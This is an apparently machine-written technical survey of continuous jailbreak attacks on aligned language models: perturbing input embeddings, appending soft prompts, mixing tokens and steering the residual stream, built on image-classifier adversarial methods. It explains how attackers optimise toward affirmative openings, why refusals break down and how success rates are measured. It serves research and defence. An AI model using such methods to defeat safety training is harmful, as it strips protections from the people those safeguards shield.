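# Continuous attacks on aligned language models: perturbing input embeddings and the residual stream

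## Background: adversarial examples, transformers and safety training

A continuous attack on a language model changes the numbers inside the model instead of the words typed into it. A language model first converts text into vectors (lists of numbers) and then computes on those vectors, so anyone running the model on their own machine can alter them directly. The altered vectors need not correspond to any text. These attacks usually target aligned models, which their developers have trained, after initial training on large amounts of text, to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. They are usually run on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because a company that serves its model through a chat window normally accepts only text and images, not vectors.

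Researchers developed this attack method from 2013 onwards on image classifiers, and most of its vocabulary still comes from that work. How much of the method carries over to language models depends on how those models convert text into vectors.

### From text to next-token probabilities

When a user types a question, a program called the tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on a family of open-weight models, describes a list of 128,000 tokens and reports an average of 3.94 characters per token on a sample of English. Llama 3 is no longer a leading model, but Meta documented it well and its dimensions make a convenient example.

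Each token has an index in the list, and the model uses the index to look up one row of a large table. That row is the token's embedding. In the smallest Llama 3 model, which has 8 billion parameters, an embedding has 4,096 coordinates. As a formula, the lookup is a matrix product: if $t_i$ is a vector with a 1 at the token's index and 0 everywhere else, and $E$ is the table, then

$$e_i = t_i^\top E, \qquad E \in \mathbb{R}^{128{,}000 \times 4{,}096}.$$

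A model that represents each token as 4,096 numbers converts a twenty-token question into 81,920 numbers and computes only with numbers until it produces output.

The network that works on these numbers is a transformer, a stack of layers (32 of them in this model). It keeps one running vector at each token position, the residual stream, which starts out as the embedding. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out this view of the architecture: the residual stream is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers, and it does no processing of its own. They worked on toy models of at most two layers. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) writes the same sum for a standard transformer of any depth. With $h^{(0)}$ for the starting vector, layer $\ell$ computes

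$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + \Delta h_{\text{attention}}^{(\ell)} + \Delta h_{\text{feed-forward}}^{(\ell)}.$$

The attention part moves information from one token position to another, which is how the vector at the last position comes to depend on the whole question. The feed-forward part is a smaller network that works on each position separately. After the last layer the model multiplies the final vector by one more matrix to get a score $z_k$ for every token $k$ in the list, and turns the scores into probabilities:

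$$p(k) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

Any user can change the text, but someone who holds the weights can also change the embeddings before the first layer runs. They can also add a vector to the residual stream at a later point, such as after layer 12 of a 32-layer model, at one token position or at all of them. Because layers only add to the stream, this change persists through the remaining 20 layers unless one of them adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components clear information from the stream in this way. Neither method changes the model's parameters, so removing the perturbation restores the original model.

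The weights also make it possible to compute the gradient, which is more useful than access. The gradient measures how much a small change in each of the 81,920 numbers would raise or lower the probability of any chosen output. Backpropagation, the procedure developers use for training, can compute it because every step from the embeddings to the final probabilities is differentiable.

### How a model learns to refuse

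Initial training teaches a model to continue text, including harmful text. The model learns to refuse harmful requests in later training. Meta's recipe for Llama 3 is fairly typical and has two main stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on prompts paired with good responses, some chosen for helpfulness and some for safety. In the second, direct preference optimisation (DPO), it trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, which shifts probability from the worse response to the better one. Both stages include borderline prompts, which the model should answer even though they resemble harmful requests.

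Safety training data includes borderline prompts because models can easily learn to refuse too often. Meta tracked both a violation rate, which measures how often the model produced something it should not have, and a false refusal rate, noting that a model that always refuses is perfectly safe but useless. Balancing the two was harder in small models, and the 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter one to reach comparable safety.

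*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for attacks and defences, describes the usual product of such training as a "refusal mechanism", by which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines it. This describes behaviour but does not specify where in the network the identification happens or how easily it can be disturbed. The training recipe above also uses only text, so every embedding the model received while learning to refuse was a row of the table $E$. A continuous attack can supply vectors that are not in that table.

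A jailbreak is a prompt that gets an aligned model to do what it would otherwise refuse. Many jailbreaks are written in ordinary language. Meta's own testers succeeded with fictional framings, assigned personas and conversations that escalated gradually, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* says that users may find new ones. Developers therefore often add filters, such as Meta's Llama Guard, that screen the model's inputs and outputs. But a filter is a separate program, so a person who has downloaded the weights can choose not to run it.

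### How researchers decide that an attack worked

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR). Mazeika and colleagues define it for a harmful behaviour $y$, an attack method $g$ that produces test inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$, and a target model $f$ that writes a reply of $T$ tokens:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y, g, f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\, y\big).$$

Here $c$ is the judge, a classifier (often a language model) that returns 1 if the reply exhibits the behaviour and 0 if not. The ASR depends heavily on $c$, but early papers chose it rather casually, and many just searched the reply for stock phrases. Mazeika and colleagues found that, under such a measure, changing the length of the replies could move the ASR by up to 30%, which makes results from different papers almost impossible to compare. They fixed the length at 512 tokens and proposed some difficult test cases for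 judges. A reply that opens with a refusal and then carries out the request should count as a success for the attacker. Random harmless paragraphs should not count, and neither should harmful text that answers some other request. Many judges then in use were not robust to these cases.

Even a good judge only assesses whether the model complied, not whether the reply was accurate or would have helped anyone do harm. Incoherent replies are a particular concern when the input is no longer text, so *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) also measured the perplexity of the attacked model's replies, which is how improbable they are under the unattacked base model.

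The same paper introduced a more lenient count, the cumulative ASR, under which an attack succeeds on a request if at least one of several attempts does. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of success, at least one of twenty would succeed with probability $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. For harmful requests, Schwinn and colleagues' twenty attempts are checks spaced along a single optimisation run, so they are not independent and the formula doesn't apply exactly. Cumulative and single-attempt figures should still be labelled when they are reported together.

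### Adversarial examples

The image work began with Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. An image classifier $f$ takes a vector $x$ of pixel values between 0 and 1 and returns a label. One would expect a barely visible change to leave the label alone. To test this, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that produces a wrong label $l$ of their choosing:

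$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m.$$

They found such changes for every network and image they tried, and named the results adversarial examples. In one set of pictures, AlexNet, a leading classifier at the time, labelled visibly different objects "ostrich" after changes that a person can hardly see.

Random changes are much less effective than adversarial ones. On images of handwritten digits, a small network with two hidden layers got every image wrong after adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, while random noise about five times as large caused errors on only 5% of images. So the network tolerates changes in almost every direction and fails in a few particular ones, which an attacker has to look for. Different networks share some of these directions. In the digit experiments, images made to fool one network also fooled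 others at rates between 2% and 87%. Szegedy and colleagues also computed adversarial changes to the outputs of hidden layers, so the idea of perturbing a network's internal activations dates from the start of the field.

Their search was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step. Let $J(\theta, x, y)$ be the loss of a network with parameters $\theta$, a number that is high when the network does badly on input $x$ with true label $y$. The perturbation is

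$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The fast gradient sign method moves each input coordinate by the same amount $\epsilon$, in whichever direction increases the loss. Here $\epsilon$ is the perturbation radius in the max norm, which measures a perturbation by its largest coordinate in absolute value.

Why should such small movements matter? Goodfellow and colleagues answered with a linear score, $w^\top x$, a weighted sum of the inputs. Take 4,096 inputs, let every weight have size 0.01 (some positive, some negative), and allow each input to move by 0.05. Moving each input in the direction of its weight's sign changes every term of the sum by 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, always the same way, so the total shift is

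$$\epsilon\, m\, n = 0.05 \times 0.01 \times 4{,}096 = 2.048,$$

where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ the number of inputs. If the score feeds a two-way classifier of the standard logistic kind, a shift from −1 to about +1.05 takes the probability of the second class from 27% to 74%. An attacker restricted to one input would have to move it by about 205 to get the same effect.

With random signs, the terms mostly cancel, and the typical shift is $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or 0.032, which is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{n} = 64$. The gap between a chosen perturbation and a random one therefore widens as the number of inputs grows, which fits what Szegedy and colleagues saw with noise.

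The one-step attack worked on real networks too. A simple classifier that confused handwritten 3s and 7s in 1.6% of cases got 99% wrong when attacked at $\epsilon = 0.25$. For GoogLeNet, a much deeper network trained on photographs, an attack with radius 0.007, about the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can store, changed the label of an example image.

Linearity may not be the right explanation for deep networks, because it assumes that the network behaves like a linear function near the input. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that an image and its adversarial version lie in different linear regions, with more bends along the attack direction than along a random one. The arithmetic above is exact for a linear score and only an intuition for anything deeper, but the attack doesn't depend on the explanation. Researchers are still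 studying adversarial examples for images, as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) shows.

If the loss surface bends, one large step is a poor way to climb it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made many small steps the standard method. They first fix a perturbation set $\mathcal{S}$, the collection of changes the attacker may make, and then repeat

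$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x + \mathcal{S}}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

$L$ is the loss, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ is a projection that returns any point outside the permitted set to the nearest point inside it. This method is called projected gradient descent (PGD). In the max norm, the projection clips each coordinate to the radius. With a radius of 0.05 and steps of 0.02, a coordinate that moves the same way three times from zero would reach 0.06, and the projection puts it back at 0.05. In the Euclidean norm, the projection shrinks the whole perturbation to the permitted length if it is too long. The same radius therefore permits different perturbations in the two norms. The perturbation in the worked example has size 0.05 in the max norm and $0.05 \times \sqrt{4{,}096} = 3.2$ in the Euclidean norm.

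Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and got nearly the same final loss every time. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, which is why PGD became a standard way to test defences and to generate examples for adversarial training. An attacker who wants one specific output, rather than any error, minimises the loss for that output by subtracting the gradient step instead of adding it. Attacks on language models usually take this form.

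### Pixels and tokens

All of this requires inputs that can change by small amounts, as pixels can. An 8-bit pixel has only 256 levels, but they are ordered and close together, so a step along the gradient always lands near a valid image.

Tokens have no such order. Token 5,001 is not slightly more than token 5,000, and no token lies a short way from "cat" in the direction of "dog". The gradient with respect to an embedding is easy to compute, but following it leads to a vector that belongs to no token. Rounding to the nearest row of the embedding table doesn't solve this. Any movement shorter than half the distance to the closest other row rounds back to the original token. A longer one can reach a different token, but the gradient predicts that token's effect only roughly. The attacker therefore has to search through combinations of tokens. Twenty free token positions allow $128{,}000^{20}$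 strings, about $10^{102}$, and there are some 2.6 million ways to swap just one of the twenty. Text attacks such as greedy coordinate gradient use the gradient to pick promising swaps and then test them.

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) recount in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* that when Carlini and colleagues attacked models that accept both pictures and text, attacks through the picture succeeded because it gave the attacker a continuous input, while the text attacks of the day struggled.

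An attacker who can modify any language model's embeddings has a continuous input to perturb, even if the model doesn't accept images, and can use the sign-gradient step and PGD almost unchanged. The limit on perturbation size is harder to transfer. Mądry and colleagues chose their perturbation set to capture visual similarity, so a small radius meant that the perturbed image looked the same to a person. A radius of 0.05 around an embedding has no such meaning, because people don't view embeddings.

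## What counts as a continuous attack, and who can carry one out

The perturbation set $\mathcal{S}$ determines what the attacker may change, so two continuous attacks can use the same optimiser and still be very different. Most work on language models uses one of four sets, and a result for one doesn't automatically hold for another.

### Four perturbation sets

The set closest to the image work allows a limited change to every token of the prompt. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, define it for a prompt with embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_n$, each with $d$ coordinates:

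$$\mathcal{S}_{\text{bounded}} = \big\{(\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n) : \delta_i \in \mathbb{R}^d,\ \|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon \text{ for every } i\big\}.$$

The model receives $e_i + \delta_i$ in place of $e_i$. Each token's perturbation $\delta_i$ can have norm up to $\epsilon$, so longer prompts allow a larger total change. With the Euclidean norm and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the combined perturbation across twenty tokens can have length up to $0.05 \times \sqrt{20} \approx 0.22$.

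In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn and colleagues leave the prompt as it is and append $k$ extra vectors $v_1, \dots, v_k$, so the model receives

$$(e_1, \dots, e_n, v_1, \dots, v_k), \qquad v_j \in \mathbb{R}^d.$$

A sequence of this kind is a soft prompt. The vectors may have any size, and only their number limits the attacker. An attacker can choose separately whether to append vectors and whether to bound the size of the perturbation. For example, in their 2023 paper, Schwinn and colleagues added an unbounded perturbation to embeddings already in the input.

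A third set stays closer to text. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, let the attacker choose a weight for every token in the list, and the model receives the weighted average of the embeddings:

$$e = w^\top E, \qquad w_k \ge 0, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1.$$

This set includes a vector that is half "cat" and half "dog", as well as every ordinary token, for which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. A weighted average can't be longer than the longest vector in it, so mixtures have a size limit that soft prompts lack. Geisler and colleagues want their attack to produce text. After each gradient step, they project back onto valid weights, and a further projection concentrates the weight on a few tokens. In one example run, this narrowed the choice from about 65,000 tokens per position to about 10. They then take the token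 with the largest weight at each position.

The remaining set lies deeper in the network. The attacker picks some layers $\Lambda$ and some token positions $P$, and adds a vector to the residual stream at each:

$$h_i^{(\ell)} \leftarrow h_i^{(\ell)} + \delta_i^{(\ell)}, \qquad \ell \in \Lambda,\ i \in P.$$

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, settled on perturbing four evenly spaced layers, with a separate limit on the Euclidean norm of the perturbation at each. They perturbed only the prompt positions. For a twenty-token prompt in the smallest Llama 3 model, this gives the attacker 327,680 numbers to adjust, four times as many as perturbing the input embeddings. A residual-stream intervention can also follow a rule that depends on the vector it modifies, such as deleting that vector's component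 along one direction.

An attack's name does not always match where it perturbs the model. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, describes his method as an attack on activations, but his detailed experiments perturb the embedding layer's output, so they are embedding-space attacks.

### Targets, and how many prompts one perturbation must serve

The perturbation set leaves open what the attacker wants. Write $L(\delta, y)$ for the model's loss on a reply $y$ under perturbation $\delta$. An untargeted attack makes the proper reply $y$ unlikely, and a targeted attack makes a chosen bad reply $\hat{y}$ likely:

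$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\delta, y) \quad \text{(untargeted)}, \qquad \min_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\delta, \hat{y}) \quad \text{(targeted)}.$$

An untargeted attack is often enough against an image classifier, since any wrong label is an error. Fort treats a language model as a classifier whose classes are all the possible continuations, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion continuations of just two tokens. So making a refusal less likely may only produce gibberish. Jailbreaks generally need a targeted attack, and the usual target is only the opening of a compliant reply. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) found in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that a model that begins with harmful output continues to produce it without further help from the attacker.

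An individual attack optimises a new perturbation for every prompt. A universal attack optimises a single one for a set of $N$ prompts,

$$\min_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} L_i(\delta, \hat{y}_i),$$

and its real test is whether it also works on prompts outside that set.

A successful individual attack may not show that the model already had the answer, because the perturbation has enough room to carry it. A vector of 2,048 sixteen-bit numbers can store 32,768 bits, while picking one token out of 50,000 takes about 16. In a 1.4-billion-parameter model with vectors of this size, Fort perturbed a single vector and could dictate more than 100 output tokens about half the time. Those tokens were random, so the sequence can't have been stored in the model beforehand. For this reason Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations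 of LLM Capabilities*, used only universal attacks. One perturbation that has to work for any prompt can hardly contain the answer to each, so a correct answer is much better evidence that the knowledge was in the model. Schwinn and colleagues reduce the problem in individual attacks by optimising only for the affirmative opening, which keeps the substance of the answer out of the target.

### Why "small" has no agreed meaning

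Because a radius around an embedding can't stand for visual similarity, researchers have chosen it in other ways.

Xhonneux and colleagues set $\epsilon$ as a fraction of the average size of a model's token embeddings. They used 0.05 for Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, 0.075 for Zephyr 7B, and 0.1 for Gemma and Phi-3-mini. A fraction makes sense because embedding scales can differ between models, so the same absolute $\epsilon$ could be large in one model and negligible in another. At 0.05, a perturbation spread evenly over all coordinates changes each by about 5% of its typical size.

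These values, however, come from trial and error rather than any idea of similarity. Xhonneux and colleagues needed a radius for adversarial training and varied it between 0.00125 and 0.3. Larger values tended to make models more robust but less useful. Their $\epsilon$ is small in the sense that a model can train against it and remain useful. Sheshadri and colleagues also chose their limits by trying several.

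An attacker has no such model to protect. Schwinn and colleagues drop the limit on perturbation size because they want to know the worst the model can do. Their attacker is therefore stronger than those in most work on images.

The network computes on the perturbed vector without rounding it to the nearest token in the embedding table, so its output may change a great deal while the nearest token stays the same. We could define a perturbation as small if the vector would still round to the original token, but this definition, though precise, wouldn't tell us much about behaviour.

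Fort instead measures the size of an attack by how many numbers the attacker controls. When the attack perturbed a fraction $f$ of the coordinates at each of $a$ positions, the length of output it could dictate grew roughly in proportion to $f \times a$. This kind of count is the only available measure of size for an unbounded soft prompt. A success rate for a bounded attack means little without the norm, the scale that $\epsilon$ refers to and the number of attacked positions.

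### What access each attack needs

Finding a perturbation and using it can require different kinds of access.

| Perturbation | To find it | To use it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed or appended embeddings | Gradients through the model | A way to feed vectors into the model |
| Mixture of tokens, rounded to text at the end | Gradients through the model | A text box |
| Change to the residual stream | Gradients, or at least recorded activations | Control of the program that runs the model |
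| Adversarial image | Gradients through the model, or through its image encoder | An image upload |

A user who can only send text to a model can't carry out embedding-space attacks or residual-stream interventions on it. The provider's server looks up the embeddings, and the user has no way to supply different ones. Schwinn and colleagues point out that a perturbation computed on an open-weight model doesn't transfer directly to another model, because different models have different embedding spaces. These spaces may not even have the same number of dimensions.

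Attackers round a mixture of tokens to actual tokens at the end partly because the resulting text can be typed into another model. Geisler and colleagues didn't test their attack on public assistants and do not consider it directly applicable to them, since it needs the model's parameters. An attacker would have to optimise the text on an open-weight model and hope it also worked on the public assistant.

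Anyone who has downloaded the weights avoids all of these obstacles. Hardware is not much of a barrier either. Fort attacked models of up to 2.8 billion parameters using one A100 data-centre GPU through Google Colab, and Geisler and colleagues used one A100 for models of about 7 billion. Stolen weights would give the same access, and Che and colleagues include leaked models among the risks they want to measure.

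In some systems, an outsider might also be able to alter the vectors without having the weights. Some retrieval systems, which look up documents to help a model answer, encode those documents and insert the encodings directly among the model's activations. Fort argues that whoever controls such a pipeline controls the vectors, although he didn't attack one. Finding a good perturbation would still take gradients or a great deal of trial and error. He makes the same argument about models that accept images, for which the evidence is much better.

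### Cases at the edge of the definition

An adversarial image enters through an ordinary upload button, yet it works as a continuous attack. Carlini and colleagues attacked Mini GPT-4 and LLaVA, two open models that accept pictures. In both, an image encoder $V$ turns the pixels $x$ into features and a projection $Q$ maps the features into the embedding space. The language model then receives them as a sequence of vectors that need not match any token. The attacker can reach the set

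$$\{\, Q(V(x)) : x \in [0,1]^m \,\},$$

where $m$ is the number of pixel values. Someone who can write the vectors directly has more freedom than this, but every step is differentiable, so the gradient runs all the way back to the pixels.

The smaller set was large enough for Carlini and colleagues to make both models, and a third called LLaMA Adapter, begin their replies with a chosen toxic phrase in every case. They started from random noise and put no effective limit on the radius. The mean Euclidean distortion ranged from 0.86 for LLaVA to 3.91 for LLaMA Adapter. They reported distortion only to show how easy the attacks were, and saw "no inherent reason" to minimise it. They call LLaVA ten times more vulnerable than the others, but the others' mean distortions are only about 3 to 4.5 times LLaVA's. They judged success by searching the reply for the toxic phrase, so the result is strong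 evidence that an attacker can control a few words, but weaker evidence about longer harmful answers.

An attacker may not need access to the language model to make adversarial images. *Jailbreak in pieces* (2023) reported high success rates against several multimodal models with images made using only the image encoder. MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA both use existing encoders from the widely used CLIP family, unchanged. A company that keeps its language model secret but uses an unchanged public encoder may therefore let attackers compute a useful part of the gradient.

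Images also widen the range of possible attackers. Carlini and colleagues distinguish a malicious user from a malicious third party, whose data reaches the model because an honest user copies it or an automated assistant reads it. An honest user may look at the picture first, so keeping the perturbation small again serves its original purpose of hiding the change from people. Much of this should apply to any input that an encoder turns into vectors. Carlini and colleagues expected audio to bring new vulnerabilities, and Schwinn and colleagues ask researchers to state which input types an attack uses, such as images or audio.

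A soft prompt trained for a legitimate task, such as summarising reports, can use the same perturbation set and optimiser as a universal embedding-space attack, with a different target. The vectors count as an attack only when somebody uses them to get behaviour that the developers trained the model to avoid, or information that they meant to withhold.

One experiment by Schwinn and colleagues is close to this line. They trained a soft prompt on 527 pairs of sentences from the first Harry Potter book, so that Llama 3 would predict the second sentence from the first. On 100 other pairs, a score for word overlap with the real second sentence rose from 0.11 to 0.22. They describe this as extracting training data, but somebody training a soft prompt to continue a novel would use the same procedure, and part of the gain may come from matching the book's style.

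Prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply, is a discrete attack because every vector involved is a row of the embedding table. It doesn't work through every text interface, since some chat applications let users control only their own messages and insert the markers between turns themselves. Someone running the weights can also write the opening of the reply. Embedding-space attacks usually try to make the model generate the same opening words, so a study of them needs prefilling as a comparison to show how much the optimisation added. Sheshadri and colleagues test prefilling as a separate attack, and it succeeded on 27.7% of requests against Llama 2 7B and 48.8% against Llama 3 8B, though they warn that their judge sometimes counts failures as successes.

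Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters rather than the vectors at its input, so it falls outside the definition. Che and colleagues instead group fine-tuning with perturbations of embeddings and activations under the name "model tampering", and contrast all of these with attacks that search for a prompt. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for open-weight models, uses the same grouping. It suits a developer who is deciding whether to release weights, since anyone who downloads them can fine-tune the model and perturb its embeddings and activations. It fits closed models less well, because some providers offer fine-tuning as a service but may offer no way to submit an embedding. Che and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples was enough to jailbreak GPT-3.5.

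Some attack vectors can also be stored in the model's weights. Adding one fixed vector to the residual stream after layer 12, at every position, has the same effect as adding a constant to that layer's output, which a person could save in the model file and share. Someone could also store a universal soft prompt as extra rows of the embedding table and assign new tokens to them, which any user of the modified model could then type. Storing an individual attack this way is of little use, because its vectors work only for the prompt the attacker computed them for.

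## Attacks on input embeddings

Researchers usually compare new embedding-space attacks with the one Schwinn and colleagues published in *Soft Prompt Threats*. That attack appends a few unconstrained vectors to a harmful request and adjusts them until the model is likely to begin its reply by agreeing. The paper came out as a preprint in February 2024 and at the NeurIPS conference later that year, with new figures that supersede the preprint's.

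### Optimising the appended vectors

The attack leaves the model's weights alone and changes only the appended vectors. Let $e$ be the embeddings of the request, $v$ the appended vectors, and $y_1, \dots, y_m$ the tokens of the opening that the attacker wants, such as "Sure, here is a guide". The loss adds up how improbable each of those tokens is, given everything before it:

$$L(v) = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p\big(y_j \mid e, v, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}\big).$$

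Each step then lowers the loss:

$$v^{t+1} = v^t - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_v L(v^t)\big).$$

This is the sign-gradient step from the image work, aimed at a target. It has no projection because the attacker accepts a perturbation of any size. Schwinn and colleagues also tried plain gradient descent, a version that rescales the gradient by its Euclidean length, and momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. Signed steps were the most stable. Each step updates all the vectors at once, and an attack on a single request needed only nine steps on average to get an affirmative response.

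The target stops before any harmful content, so the attack depends on the model to supply the rest.

### Why an affirmative opening carries the reply

A language model chooses each token in the light of everything already written, including its own words. The probability of a complete harmful reply therefore splits into two factors:

$$p(\text{reply} \mid \text{request}) = p(\text{opening} \mid \text{request}) \times p(\text{rest} \mid \text{request, opening}).$$

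Safety training probably acts mostly on the probability of a reply's opening. Training examples that pair a harmful request with a refusal usually refuse in the first few words, so they teach the model little about what to do once a reply has begun "Sure, here is a guide". After that opening, the model relies on its pretraining, and ordinary text that announces a guide usually goes on to provide one.

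This explanation is plausible, but a compliant opening doesn't always lead to a compliant reply. In *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) examined failed attacks. Some replies opened compliantly and then turned into a disclaimer or a refusal. Others accepted the topic but never reached any concrete steps. They then lengthened the target slightly, so that it also committed the model to a heading or a numbered list. With this change, many of the replies that had stalled went on to give steps, but those that had turned into refusals often still ended that way.

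In *Embedding Poisoning*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the *Soft Prompt Threats* attack on Llama-2-7B and let the model write a full reply. The attack produced the wanted opening nearly 100% of the time, and their classifier counted 74% of the attacks as successful. By this rough measure, about a quarter of the compliant openings did not lead to a harmful answer.

A low loss also doesn't guarantee that the model will write the opening. The loss scores each target token with the earlier target tokens already in place. If a model gives each of ten target tokens a probability of 0.9, the loss is low, but sampling from those probabilities will produce all ten only $0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$ of the time.

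### What the 100% counts

Schwinn and colleagues used HarmBench's standard behaviours and judge for their main experiment. Individual attacks reached a cumulative ASR of 100% on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, Mistral and Llama 2, and on two models trained with circuit breakers, a defence that acts on hidden activations. They also reached 100% on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, so its larger size did not protect it.

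The universal attack is a harder test. Schwinn and colleagues fitted one perturbation on half of the behaviours and tested it on the other half. The attack succeeded on 91.6% of these for Llama-2-7B-Chat, and on 97.5% and 96.25% for the circuit-breaker versions of Mistral and Llama 3. These results are better evidence that the models could already produce such replies than the 100% figure is, because the perturbation was not fitted to the behaviours it was tested on.

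Cumulative ASR is a generous measure. For requests $q_1, \dots, q_n$ with replies $r_i^1, \dots, r_i^m$ to each, and a judge $c$ that returns 1 for a success,

$$\text{C-ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{j}\, c\big(r_i^j, q_i\big).$$

The maximum is inside the sum, so each request is scored by its own best attempt. If an attack succeeded on a different 5% of the requests at each of its twenty checks, the cumulative ASR would be 100%, even though the success rate at each check was only 5%.

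The real gap between the two counts was smaller than that, but it was substantial for at least one model. In their preprint, Schwinn and colleagues scored replies by searching for refusal phrases. By that measure, individual attacks on Llama 2 had a success rate of 68.5% at the first affirmative response and 100% over the whole run. The NeurIPS version also reports 100%, but it has no single-check figures for comparison.

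Whether the measure is too lenient depends on the question it is used to answer. Schwinn and colleagues designed it mainly for models that developers had trained to forget something, and argued that such a model shouldn't reveal the information even after many attempts. An attacker running a model at home can also read twenty replies and keep the best one, but recognising the best one is hard without the knowledge they are asking for.

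The 91.6% figure is harder to interpret. The paper calls it an ASR but also states that it reports cumulative ASR unless otherwise noted. If the figure is cumulative, it may count successes from several perturbations saved during the run. That would matter because Schwinn and colleagues found in their preprint that universal perturbations from the last step performed worse than earlier ones.

All of these figures come from attacks that combine optimised vectors with prefilling. According to the appendix, Schwinn and colleagues scored each attack by supplying the request, the appended vectors and the affirmative opening, then having the model write 100 tokens. Prefilling is unlikely to account for the whole result, since it succeeded on only 27.7% of requests when Sheshadri and colleagues tried it on Llama 2 7B, with different requests and a different judge. But Schwinn and colleagues report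 no run with the opening and without the vectors, so it is unknown how much the vectors contributed. The 100-token limit is also well below the 512 tokens that HarmBench recommends, and gives a model less room to return to a refusal.

### Fluent, toxic, and possibly wrong

Schwinn and colleagues found that attacked replies had lower perplexity than ordinary ones for every model they measured, even though vectors that match no text could easily have made the models incoherent. The difference was largest for Mistral. Low perplexity rules out most gibberish, but not repetition, which is also easy for a language model to predict.

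They also scored the replies for toxicity using a classifier called toxic-bert. The attack significantly raised toxicity for Llama 2 and Mistral but not for Vicuna (p = 0.73). In a universal attack on Llama 2, lower attack loss was associated with more toxic replies, which suggests that the affirmative opening is a reasonable proxy for what the attacker wants. However, toxicity is an imperfect measure of danger, because politely worded dangerous instructions can score low.

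None of these checks covers accuracy. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the answers were correct, or whether optimising for an affirmative opening makes a model invent more. They call this a common limitation of work on such attacks. Li and colleagues describe one inaccurate answer, in which the model agreed to explain how to build a weapon and then listed flour, water, salt and baking powder. A search for refusal phrases counted that reply as a successful attack, but both of their judges marked it as safe.

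### The same attack in other hands

Several groups have rerun the *Soft Prompt Threats* attack as a baseline for their own attacks, including Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026) in *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*. None of them got a 100% success rate in every test.

| Who ran it | Requests | Success | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwinn and colleagues | HarmBench standard behaviours | 100% on every model | At least one of 20 checks, with the opening supplied |
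| Dubey and colleagues | 100 from JailbreakBench | 58% to 100%, mean 81% over six models | At least one of 20 runs |
| Yuan and colleagues | 150 from JailbreakBench and HarmBench | Mean 57% over six models | A classifier's verdict on the full reply |
| Li and colleagues | 520 from AdvBench | 18% to 49% over four models | Two judges agree on the full reply |
| Li and colleagues | 320 from HarmBench | 17% to 39% over four models | Two judges agree on the full reply |

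The rows are not strictly comparable because the models and requests differ, but success rates fall roughly as expected when the criterion for success is stricter. Llama-2-7B-Chat appears in three of the four papers, with success rates of 100%, 74%, and, depending on the benchmark, 49% or 39%.

Strictness may not be the only cause. People who rerun a rival's attack have less reason to tune it, and one result from Dubey and colleagues suggests that tuning matters. Their Mistral-7B complied at least once with 99% of the requests when they asked each one 20 times without an attack, but with only 70% under the *Soft Prompt Threats* attack, so the attack was probably spoiling the replies. Perhaps the attack can nearly always get an affirmative opening from these models, while the share of full harmful answers depends on the model, the implementation and the judge.

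### Changing the request itself

In their preprint, Schwinn and colleagues avoided altering the embeddings of the request, because the attack might overfit and degrade the text. Li and colleagues did alter them. Their method, Prompt Embedding Optimization (PEO), appends nothing. It starts from the embeddings $E^{(0)}$ of the existing prompt and minimises

$$-\log p(y \mid E) + \lambda\,\big\|E - E^{(0)}\big\|_2^2,$$

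where $y$ is the target opening. The second term penalises distance from the original embeddings. This differs from a perturbation radius, since the optimiser can go as far as it likes if the gain is worth the penalty.

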